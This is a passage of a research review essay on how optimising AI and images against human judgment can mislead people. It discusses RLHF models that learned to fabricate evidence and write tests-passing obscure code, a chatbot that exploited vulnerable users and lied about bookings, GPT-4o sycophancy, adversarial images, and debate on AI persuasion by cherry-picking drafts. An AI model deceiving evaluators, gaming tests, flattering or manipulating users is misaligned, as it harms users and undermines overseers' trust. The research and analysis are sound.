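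Training made people approve the answers more often but hardly made the answers more correct. On the reading questions, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. With a second reward model, built from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs it rose by 18.3 percentage points. Without being asked to, the reading model learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and the programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to try. These exploits act on belief, though the evaluators had only three minutes to check an answer about several thousand words.

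Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when only a few people are susceptible. They trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as going back to drugs. Most gave bad ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, but 2% gave good ones. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from how they described themselves and encouraged them to give in, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

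Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the difference, because they average over all users and most of the advice was good. In another setting, the chatbot had learned to tell customers that a failed booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk customers out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather.

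No real person took part in the experiment, and the susceptible users' descriptions often hinted that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted without that hint, as long as something in the description distinguished those users from the others. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce a chatbot that identifies and exploits a small group of users, but it does not measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves.

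### From ChatGPT's flattery to real conversations

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything, including absurd business plans and one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but A/B tests suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI released it.

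Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which includes both flattering people and agreeing with them when they are wrong. It continued after that update. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed 30 decisions with GPT-4o or the later GPT-5.2. On average, both agreement and flattery were common, and the chatbots pushed people's decisions further apart on the tasks where they were more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations made them feel good at the time, but they became less satisfied with their dealings with real people. In the worst reported cases, users have developed delusions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Moore and colleagues, who found high rates of sycophantic messages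 in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm.

Individual cases can't show how common such harm is. The best source on that is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and looked for three kinds of risk. A conversation might distort the user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgements to Claude, or do the same with personal decisions.

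Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. In these conversations, the user typically wanted a suspicion confirmed, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on that. Moderate or severe risk was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in around 8%.

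The category closest to values is users handing over moral judgements. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and Claude gave confident verdicts that they seemed to accept. This may change what someone believes about their partner, or what they decide to do, without changing what they care about. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted in a way that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages Claude wrote said afterwards, "it wasn't me". In the 1.5 million conversations, they found no case in which a user had made a moral judgement that conflicted with their values.

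This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the classifiers processed one conversation at a time and relied on users saying something that revealed the harm, such as expressing regret. Someone whose values had changed would probably have no regrets to express, so the method can detect people acting against their values but would miss a successful attempt to replace those values.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. Ratings were still above average when users had actually adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that conflicted with those values. People seem to mark a chatbot down for harm they notice, but they don't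 notice that a belief they hold is false. A company that trained directly on these ratings would reward some of the conversations it most needs to avoid. Anthropic's own reward model was less biased than the raw ratings, and in a test it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such replies.

### Do people just like it?

One objection is that people return to a feed or a flattering chatbot because they enjoy it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. GPT-4o's flattery had been in the news for months by then, so at least some of those users knew they were asking for a flattering model. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

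But people will also give up money to use these products less, which is hard to explain if all their use is freely chosen. In 2022 Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some got an app that let them set daily limits on their future use. They used social media and similar apps about 16% less over 12 weeks, and on average people were willing to give up a few dollars for three weeks' access to the limits. The researchers estimated that lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on their economic model, and more than two-thirds of the use would still have other explanations.

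Other people's use can also keep someone on a platform. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok for four weeks. They wanted $59 on average if everyone else stayed on it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. The students used TikTok because the others did, not necessarily because they lacked self-control, and many would have preferred that nobody used it.

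Both experiments are evidence that some use fails the test of endorsement, because people chose less of it when they could decide in advance. They also suggest that the products had not changed these people's values much. If the feed had changed what they cared about, they would have had no reason to pay for a lock on their phones. Someone who buys one still cares about sleep, work or friends, and is trying to protect them from a habit.

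## Images computed to change what people see, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, vision researchers have optimised images against neural networks and then shown them to people to see whether they have the same effect. Companies that test pages and feeds, by contrast, learn what works on people by testing on them directly.

### A glimpse of a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), a team led by Google researchers, ran the first thorough test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They used photographs from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph so that neural networks would mistake it for the other category in its pair.

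To help the images transfer to people, the researchers optimised each one against ten networks at once, because a change that misleads ten networks is more likely to mislead another. They also put a filter in front of the networks that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does, so that the optimiser couldn't rely on details that viewers would never see. Each colour value could change by up to 32 of 256 brightness levels. People can notice a change that large, but with time to look they generally still recognised a cat correctly.

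The 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds before ten flashes of a random high-contrast pattern replaced it. They pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture, for example as a cat or a dog. People make some mistakes even with ordinary photographs shown this briefly, so a small extra effect shows up in the error rate.

An altered picture might cause more mistakes just because it is a worse picture. To check this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the same alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version contains just as much change, but it no longer lines up with the picture, so a stroke that blurred the edge of a cat's ear now falls on the carpet. The normal alterations misled two networks not used to make them on 57 to 89% of images, depending on the category and the test, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on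 fewer than 1.5%.

People, too, made more mistakes with the normal alterations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data and gives the difference as 4 to 9 percentage points.

People may make more mistakes with an altered picture of a cat just because it looks less like a cat. To test whether the alteration steered people towards a particular answer, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures that belonged to neither category. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. Both answers are wrong, so an untargeted effect would leave the choice at 50:50. People chose the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, most clearly for spiders and snakes. The bias was statistically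 significant only when they answered quickly.

Some of the extra mistakes may have happened because the alterations hid parts of the animal. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, and people got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, against 8.9% of those with flipped alterations. At 32 levels, an alteration that lines up with the animal can hide the parts people need to recognise it, whereas a flipped one hides something else. But hiding parts of a picture can't easily explain why an aeroplane would look more like a dog than a cat.

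It is also unclear why having more time to look protects people. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones, which these networks lack, may make human sight more robust. But they note that people with plenty of time could be just as vulnerable to other images that this kind of network doesn't help to find.

### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019), two psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, tested whether people could predict the networks' mistakes. They used several kinds of image, including "fooling images", which are patterns of stripes, blobs or coloured static that a network confidently labels as some object. In their first experiment, people saw 48 fooling images and, for each, chose between the network's label and a random one. They picked the network's label 74%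 of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When another group chose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

That last figure is the share of people counted as agreeing with the network, not the share of answers that matched it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that the difference is large. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network about once, so a group of people guessing at random would score about 45% by this method. The average participant matched the network on only about 10% of the images, and none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on half of them.

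The agreement also depended on which wrong answers people could choose from. One of the images is a glowing orange curve that the network labels "volcano". People tend to pick "volcano" if the other options are random objects, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can also have a glowing orange curve. When Dujmović and colleagues offered four well-matched options for each of ten images, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. They also made new static-like images that two networks labelled confidently, and people chose those labels no more often than chance.

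I think Dujmović and colleagues are right that the agreement is weak, although 10% is about five times chance, so people and networks seem to pick up some of the same features. But neither study shows that people can be fooled. A participant can work out that a network would call an orange blob a bagel without thinking it is one. Zhou and Firestone drew this distinction too, noting that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda.

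### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether changes as small as those in the machine-learning experiments affect people who can look for as long as they like. They altered photographs by 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Someone with time to study an altered photograph of an omelette will still say that it shows an omelette, so they put two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat.

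Three experiments of this kind each had almost 400 online participants. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices moved from 50% towards the version the networks favoured.

| The two versions on the screen | Lean | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to be more cat-like for networks, and the same cat altered to be less so | 3 to 5 points | One version may simply be sharper |
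| A photograph altered towards a target, and the same alteration flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | The alteration may be more noticeable when it lines up with the picture |
| A photograph altered towards one target, such as a cat, and towards another, such as a truck | 5 to 7 points | The question is strange, and people may interpret it differently |

The left-right flip is a stricter control than the upside-down flip used in 2018, because the two sides of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. The alterations distorted the picture more noticeably when they lined up with it, but a further test suggested that people weren't basing their choices on the distortion.

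The comparison between two targets is the most convincing. People saw the same kind of image pair but were sometimes asked to pick the more cat-like version and sometimes the more truck-like one. Someone who always preferred the sharper or the more distorted version would pick it for both questions, and so would be right for one target and wrong for the other. If people's choices tend to change with the question, that tendency must come from something about cats and trucks.

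The effect on people is real but very small. When the alteration was only 2 levels, people in this experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. If the alteration decided some choices and a coin toss decided the rest, a rate of 52% would mean that the alteration decided 4% of people's choices and coin tosses supplied the other 48 points. For the network, the alteration would have decided about 71%.

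People could still tell what the photograph showed. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to classify single altered images, they made relatively few mistakes, even at 16 levels. The alterations influenced people's choices only when they had almost no other basis for choosing. Two of the researchers later described the work for a general audience in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024). "Influence" is a fair word for the effect, provided it isn't taken to mean that people were tricked.

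Veerabadran and colleagues worry that even a weak effect could be reliable across a large population, especially because software can produce such images automatically. This could happen when people choose between two nearly identical things, such as two photographs of the same hotel room. It is less likely when they have other reasons to prefer one option, because in the experiments those reasons easily outweighed the images' effect.

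They also compared alterations made with a convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighbouring patches, and a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts directly. When people saw one alteration from each, they more often judged the self-attention version to be closer to the target. The self-attention alterations tended to follow edges in the photograph, and the network that produced them relied somewhat more on shape. A surrogate network that uses the same features as people should therefore produce stronger effects.

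### Networks that have learned to resist attacks

Later in 2023, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo at MIT found a much better surrogate. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, they used networks that had been through adversarial training, the main defence against attacks.

An example with invented numbers shows why this should help. Suppose an optimiser alters an image to raise an ordinary network's score for "dog", and the total change is limited. Each unit of change raises the score by 10 if it adds a faint texture that happens to go with dogs, and by 1 if it draws part of a muzzle. The optimiser therefore adds only texture, and people see only noise. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on anything that a small change can fake, so the texture loses most of its weight. The best way to raise the score is now to draw the muzzle, which people also recognise.

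Gaziv and colleagues used each network to compute alterations to photographs of nine kinds of animal, including dogs, frogs, birds and crabs. They showed the altered images to 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no flashing pattern after it, and people then chose one of nine labels.

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* limited the overall change to an image, whereas the earlier studies limited the change to each colour value. It measured the overall change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images had 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most about 388 apart on this measure. According to the paper's supplement, natural photographs are typically about 132 apart, and random noise begins to affect people's recognition at around 30.

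A budget of 30, spread evenly, changes every value by about 20 brightness levels. That is a little more than Veerabadran and colleagues' largest change and less than the one from 2018. But the optimiser doesn't have to spread this kind of budget evenly. It could leave nine-tenths of the values alone and change the rest by about 62 levels each, which is more than enough to draw something visible.

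Alterations computed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With an adversarially trained network and a budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations were optimised towards a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The 90% and 60% figures are corrected for careless clicking. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, didn't have this effect.

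Further results suggest that the effect doesn't depend on one set of pictures or a brief glance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people chose a category other than the original. The method also worked on arbitrary pictures from the internet, where people chose the target 55% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues also steered people towards a mixture of two animals, such as a frog and a bird, so that some answers went to each.

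People were still more stable than the networks. Images typically had to be altered about twice as much to change people's answers as often as those of a second network with the same design and training. This gap is far smaller than the one between people and ordinary networks, which tiny changes mislead completely.

Gaziv and colleagues call these alterations "wormholes", because a short path through the space of possible images leads to one that people place in a very different category. They don't claim that every photograph has a wormhole to every animal, or that their networks find all the wormholes that exist. A better model of human sight might find smaller alterations that have the same effect.

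### Did anyone make a mistake?

An adversarial example has to make a system respond wrongly, and it's not obvious that these viewers did. Gaziv and colleagues put "errors" in quotation marks and count a response as an error if it doesn't match the label of the original photograph. If a photograph of a dog has been changed to show a frog's eyes and mouth, "frog" is an error by that definition, but it may be the best description of the changed image.

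People who see a frog in the altered photograph of a dog are arguably not mistaken. The camera was pointing at a dog, but Gaziv and colleagues asked which label most accurately described the image, not what had been in front of the camera. By the usual measure, distance between pixels, the altered image is much closer to the original photograph than to any ordinary photograph of a frog, but that distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Adding one short stroke turns an F into an E, and someone who then reads E has not misread it.

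Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018. They assumed that their alterations were too small to change what a picture showed, noting in support that people with enough time generally still gave the original label. A quick answer could therefore be judged wrong by comparing it with the answer people gave when they had more time. They warned that anyone who wanted to fool people *without* a time limit would need a better standard than people's own judgements. With the MIT images, longer viewing, at least up to 800 milliseconds, doesn't restore the original label, so people's slower answers can't be used to show that their quick ones were wrong.

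Further work with the same kind of network suggests that the alterations add real features of the category. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, 2024) used the method in reverse, to make an image's *correct* category easier to see. For instance, one kind of moth has distinctive spots on its wings, and the enhanced images made the spots larger. The team used such images to teach beginners to recognise species of moth, types of skin lesion and signs of disease in tissue samples. The training began with easier and more strongly enhanced images, and the enhancement faded as it went on.

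Everyone took the final test on ordinary images. The people with the special training beat chance by a margin 33 to 72% larger than the control group's, and they finished training faster. The alterations can't explain all of this improvement, because choosing easier images helped too. But if the alterations had drawn attention to meaningless patterns, they should have made people worse at recognising unaltered moths.

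The MIT images therefore look to me more like very efficient edits than illusions. A stricter test would give people unlimited time and let them describe the picture in their own words. Someone who wrote "a dog with odd green patches" would have chosen "frog" earlier because the nine buttons pushed them to, whereas someone who wrote "a frog" would be reporting what the picture now looks like. The method is still remarkable. It produces a batch of 100 images in under five minutes on one graphics processor, using a total change that would barely matter if it were random.

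None of these images is a perfect example of an "adversarial example for humans". In the full machine version, a change that looks irrelevant causes a plain mistake, which the network repeats however many times it sees the image. The 2018 images caused plain mistakes, but only in people who saw them briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes do look irrelevant, but people were asked which omelette looks more like a cat, a question with no correct answer. The MIT images change what most people report, but the changes are visible and obviously relevant to the answer.

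### Surrogates for one person, and their limits

Researchers have since studied how closely a network can imitate human sight, and whether it can imitate a particular person's. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues generated almost 20,000 handwritten digits that lie near the border between two numbers, such as a 3 that could be a 5. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. Adjusting their networks to these answers made the networks about 20 percentage points better at predicting how people in general would read the ambiguous digits. Adjusting a network further to one person's answers added about 5 points, and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people.

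The researchers then tried to make images that two people would see differently. Eighteen people each answered 500 questions in the laboratory, and the researchers used the answers to fit a separate network to each person. For each pair of people, they computed new digits that one person's network classified as, say, a 3 and the other's as a 5. The pairs split between the two intended numbers only about 3 percentage points more often than they did with the general set of ambiguous digits. When they did split, the share of cases in which each person saw the number meant for them rose by about 12 points.

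This is an early, working example of a surrogate for a single person. But the digits were deliberately ambiguous, so neither person was wrong, and the personalised images worked only modestly better than images that weren't personalised.

The evidence on adversarially trained networks is more mixed than the MIT results suggest. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that people classify images generated from these networks more accurately than those generated from ordinary networks. But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that adversarially trained networks are a poor match for activity in the visual areas of monkeys' brains.

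The most direct challenge, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues), appeared in November 2026. The researchers took four of the best adversarially trained networks and searched for images that two of them would label differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They searched only among the possible outputs of a program that generates realistic pictures, which kept the images from turning into static. They made 1,008 images, and 60 people each chose between the two labels for a share of them.

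Each of the four networks matched people's choices on 48.6 to 51.3% of the images aimed at it, no better than chance. A simulation put the expected agreement at 86 to 88% if a network processed images as people do. The majority choice of other participants predicted each person's answer about 86% of the time, so the images weren't just confusing. Even when all ten people who saw an image agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

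This doesn't contradict the MIT results, because the two searches looked for different things. Gaziv and colleagues used a network to move images towards features that it shares with people. Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which networks disagree, which exposed features that each network doesn't share with people. Adversarial training also controls a network's behaviour only near natural photographs, and the new images could be far from any photograph. A network can therefore help find some pictures that change people's answers and still be badly wrong about many others.

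Reznik and colleagues' results also suggest how much these experiments could be missing. Each network's answers matched people's on 65 to 72% of the images aimed at other networks, well above its score on images aimed at itself. Many of its failures were therefore specific to it, and an attacker who optimised against the other networks would not have found them. People might also have weaknesses of their own. Experiments that rely on transfer can find only the weaknesses people share with networks, so they can't show how many others exist. Finding those would mean searching on one particular person, which would be very slow because a person can answer only a few hundred questions in a session, while a network can answer millions.

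### What the pictures left alone

Both Google teams mention that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more or less trustworthy, but neither tested this. Veerabadran and colleagues say their results suggest someone could make a politician look slightly more like a cat, but they don't know whether the same method works for anything emotional. Even if it did, a brief impression that a face is trustworthy is only one influence on what a voter believes about the politician, and it has even less bearing on what the voter wants a government to do.

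The experiments measured which button people pressed soon after seeing a picture. Misperceiving something can lead to a false belief, as when someone glimpses a stick in the grass and thinks it is a snake, but a second look usually corrects it. None of the researchers tested whether people who mistook a dog for a frog felt differently about either animal afterwards.

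## The claim that human values have adversarial examples, from 2018

The image experiments measured what people saw. In December 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, argued on LessWrong that people's values probably have a similar weakness. His short post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, reports no experiments and relies on an analogy with machine-learning systems, which tend to fail on adversarial examples and under distribution shift. People are also learning systems, put together with little foresight, and Dai saw no reason to expect their values to be exempt.

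He thinks of a person's values as a function that takes a situation and returns a judgement of how good it is. Experience can shape that function only on the situations people meet, which are a small fraction of all possible situations. He suspects its judgements of the rest are close to random.

### How a helpful AI could do harm

Dai described four ways in which even "aligned" AIs, roughly those that try to do what people want, might damage human values.

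An AI might give people power, or put them in strange situations, faster than their moral development can keep up. In his 2025 list of concerns, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai mentions power over space colonies and vast virtual environments, and acknowledges that such power might only reveal what people were already like. An AI might also create options that are irresistible to part of a person's motivation, like stronger versions of today's video games and social media. It might search for whatever a person likes most and find something that seems good to them but isn't. Someone might also ask it for moral advice and get an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

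The danger from searching is the least obvious of these. Suppose a man can judge almost any retirement plan correctly, but one plan in 10,000 triggers a flaw in his judgement and looks better to him than any good plan. If he considers ten plans, he has a 0.1% chance of meeting such a plan. If he asks an AI to search 100,000 plans and show him the one he would rate highest, he is almost certain to get one, even though the AI has done exactly what he asked.

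This depends on what kind of mistakes he makes. If he rated every plan a little too high or too low at random, the top-rated plan would be somewhat overrated but still good, and a longer search would help him. The search hurts him only if a few bad plans look spectacular to him. Dai's view that values break down in unfamiliar situations implies that such plans exist, but it doesn't show how common or how bad they are.

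Only the search and the persuasive argument resemble adversarial examples. Sudden power is a case of distribution shift, and the irresistible options would be superstimuli. The four dangers also differ in how directly they affect a person's values. The man with the bad retirement plan has made a poor choice by his own standards, and someone who can't stop playing a game may still wish they could. Of the four, a wrong moral argument is the most direct way to change what a person cares about.

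### Attack and defence

Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation. He expected a world with many AIs, some working for people who would gain if others adopted their values. He admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him.

Dai thought the attacker would have an advantage because an optimiser needs a measure of success. The attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started to behave more usefully. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to test for that. People could cut themselves off from all outside contact, but they would then lose the conversations through which they might improve their values. That loss matters more to people who are unsure of their values, as Dai is, than to people who are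 certain of them and can tell an AI to block anything that might change them.

The attacker's measure is less reliable than Dai suggests, though. An attacker can easily observe what people say and do. That is enough for anyone who wants sales or votes, so Dai's asymmetry is convincing for behaviour. But someone trying to instil real values would have trouble telling converts from people who had learned to sound like them. Chinese interrogators could count the many confessions they got, but most were from prisoners who had not come to care about Communism.

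Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, debated with Dai in 2021 how to defend people against such attacks. He imagined that AIs would screen most messages before people read them. He argued that if an attacker can predict that a message will lead someone to do something for a bad reason, an equally capable defender can predict it too and warn that person. Senders might also have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if their messages proved harmful. Christiano compared the problem to computer security and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it did not seem particularly hard in principle.

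Dai replied that the attack he feared would look like an ordinary conversation about what is right. Christiano then worked through a simple version, in which the attacker thinks of several things a person might naturally say and always picks the one that most favours some conclusion.

Some invented numbers show how powerful this could be. Suppose an AI drafts 20 replies each evening, and each would move the listener's opinion by a random amount, typically one unit, in either direction. If the AI sends a draft at random, the movements mostly cancel, and after 30 evenings the listener is typically about 5.5 units from the starting point. If it instead sends the draft that moves the listener furthest in the attacker's direction, the listener moves about 1.9 units an evening on average, or about 56 units in total, although every reply is something an honest speaker might have said. The calculation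 favours the attacker, because it assumes that the AI can predict each effect exactly and that the listener never becomes harder to move.

A defender would notice 30 replies in a row pushing the same way, which random replies would do about once in a billion times. But 30 sound arguments for a true conclusion would also all push the same way. Christiano accepted that a defender who can't see the discarded drafts may be unable to tell the two cases apart. He thought this would happen only if the right answer depended on things that other people knew and the defender didn't, or if the defender had reason to leave the answer to a wider discussion. Moral questions often seem to be like that, since people work out much of their ethics by talking to each other.

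In another exchange, a researcher suggested that the defending AI could tell its user that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still wanted to read this one. Dai doubted this would help. People can be persuaded by bad counterarguments too, so the AI could attach the same warning to every letter, including the honest ones, and reading the counterarguments would just expose the user to another attempt at persuasion.

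### Would people notice?

Most researchers who answered Dai's 2018 post agreed that AIs could corrupt human values, but they disagreed about how much the comparison with neural networks adds.

Rohin Shah, who then worked at an AI safety centre at Berkeley, thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick moral intuitions to be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar situations. But people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge, so they should be able to notice when a case is strange. An image classifier lacks this ability and labels any input with high confidence.

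Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. He pointed out that they can also fail together, because people often reason their way to what they already want to believe. Careful discussion among friends might eventually lead people to the right answer, but perhaps only the minority who are especially good at it, and an attacker could do a lot of damage first. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases where people had already exploited one another's weaknesses.

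Shah came to agree, on balance, that wrong but extremely persuasive arguments probably exist, but he kept an important reservation. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from those people evolved in, whereas networks misclassify adversarial images that are very close to the ones they trained on. That difference counts heavily against the strong version of Dai's analogy. A panda with invisible noise still looks like an ordinary panda to people. The moral equivalent would be an everyday situation in which changing one trivial detail made a decent person approve of cruelty, and Dai's examples are nothing like that. Cults surround their members for months, and even the Unification Church's recruiters failed with most of their guests.

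In a later discussion, another commenter added that people rarely handle new situations alone. Someone works out how to think about something new by reflecting and experimenting, then explains it to others, who improve on it. If so, testing one person in isolation would underestimate how well people cope, and an attacker would have a reason to keep the target away from friends.

In the 2018 thread, Christiano instead questioned what the comparison with neural networks added, because he thought the details of the problem and the possible remedies were so different for people and programs. He had no doubt that people behave badly on some inputs, and he thought deliberating well was much harder than manipulating someone's values.

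Dai said it had changed his estimate of the scale of the problem. He used to think people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. Now he thought people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region, with bad behaviour all around it.

That is a much stronger claim, and the analogy can't establish it. Researchers know that images which fool networks are everywhere because they looked for them and found one near almost every photograph they tried. Nobody has searched human values in this way. Gaziv and colleagues found "wormholes" between pictures of different animals, which Dai later cited as a sign that people aren't perfectly robust, but those images change what people see rather than what they value.

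### Can values be wrong?

The commenter cyberbyte raised the deepest objection. An image classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because the picture shows a panda. If a person's values are the standard for judging what is good for that person, it is hard to see how those values could be wrong.

The same gap blocks adversarial training, the standard defence. Adversarial training works on images because engineers assume that a slightly altered picture of a panda should still be labelled "panda". Dai noted in a later discussion that training an AI to judge how good a situation is would require correct answers for every strange situation that a powerful optimiser might produce. Only humans could supply those answers, and they may be vulnerable to adversarial examples themselves.

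Dai replied to cyberbyte that a person's random answers in very strange situations shouldn't count as their real values. Cyberbyte questioned whether such answers are any more arbitrary than other values, arguing that if you can give a reason for a value, you hold it for the sake of something else, so the most basic values must all lack reasons. Cyberbyte also doubted that people would answer randomly in very strange situations, and thought they would be indifferent if asked to rank two states of the world that meant nothing to them.

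Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought some values were more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood from familiar situations, or that has a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the person's brain. He thought the random answers were closer to the cosmic ray case.

Dai changed his view slightly in response to the point about indifference. He suggested that people apply their values to a mental picture of a situation, and that some situations are too alien for them to form one. Adversarial examples might therefore exist for the mental process that forms this picture. His example was charities that achieve very little, which may appeal to donors by fooling the part of the mind that estimates how much good a gift does.

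This is a good example of a different problem. A donor who learns the truth can switch to a better charity, so the bad charity exploited a false belief rather than the donor's values.

Another commenter later argued that either people can never recognise the inputs that corrupt their values, so nobody can solve the problem, or they can recognise them and are therefore already immune. But people can recognise a mistake too late, as many smokers do, or recognise it in somebody else.

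### Three standards and one conversion

Calling a change in someone's values "corruption" requires a standard for judging whether the new values are worse than the old ones. That standard could be the judgment of the person before the change, their judgment after it, or whether they approve once they know exactly how it happened.

Suppose Nora believes she owes far more to her children than to strangers. She discusses ethics with an AI every evening for a month. By the end she thinks a stranger's welfare matters as much as her children's, and she plans to give away the money she had saved for their education. In an honest version, the AI gives her the best arguments it knows on both sides. In a rigged version, it writes 20 drafts each evening and sends the one that will move her furthest towards valuing strangers and her children equally. Nora moves from the first view to the second in both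 versions.

If we judge by the earlier Nora's values, both months corrupted her, because on the first day she would have been appalled by the result. This standard protects people from manipulation, but it also prevents them from learning anything important about ethics. It would count as corrupted the reader who came to care about pigs after looking for a reason not to. It can also contradict itself, because each evening's Nora might accept the small step to the next evening's view, although the Nora of the first day would reject the view on the thirtieth. Dai worries that frightened people will still adopt this standard by asking their AIs to protect them from any drift in their values, when neither they nor the AIs can tell drift from progress.

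The later Nora approves of both months. She has one advantage over her earlier self as a judge, because she has heard the arguments. But her approval becomes less reliable as the manipulation becomes more effective, since manipulation that fully succeeds leaves no regret. The researcher who proposed the warning about letters also described an AI that injects someone with heroin because it predicts that they will then want more. After the injection, that person may have no complaint.

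Endorsement with full knowledge is the only one of the three standards that can distinguish the two versions. To apply it, someone would have to show Nora how the AI chose its replies. In the honest version, she would find nothing she had reason to mind. In the rigged version, she would also see the 570 drafts the AI threw away. She might find good answers there to the arguments that had convinced her, and change her mind back. She might also decide that the arguments were sound, and then it would be odd to insist that she was corrupted, however bad the AI's intentions were.

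Asking Nora beforehand also helps, if the question is about the method and not the result. On the first day she might well agree to a month of balanced discussion, wherever it led, but refuse a month of replies selected to push her one way. Asking about the method gives her earlier self a say without letting it forbid every change of mind.

Endorsement has its own weaknesses, because many ordinary values have causes that people would rather not hear about. Dai thinks morality is largely a status game in which people adopt values that win them respect, but would lose some of that respect by admitting it. A man who learned that he gives to charity mainly to impress his friends might stop giving, and it's not clear that this would be better for him or the world.

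A more serious difficulty is that the explanation is also an input. If the AI that persuaded Nora also explains how it did so, it can optimise the explanation too. Someone else would have to explain it, and Nora would still have to be able to weigh what she heard. If the month had changed how she weighs reasons, as well as which conclusions she accepts, it might pass the test anyway.

### What a lasting corruption would look like

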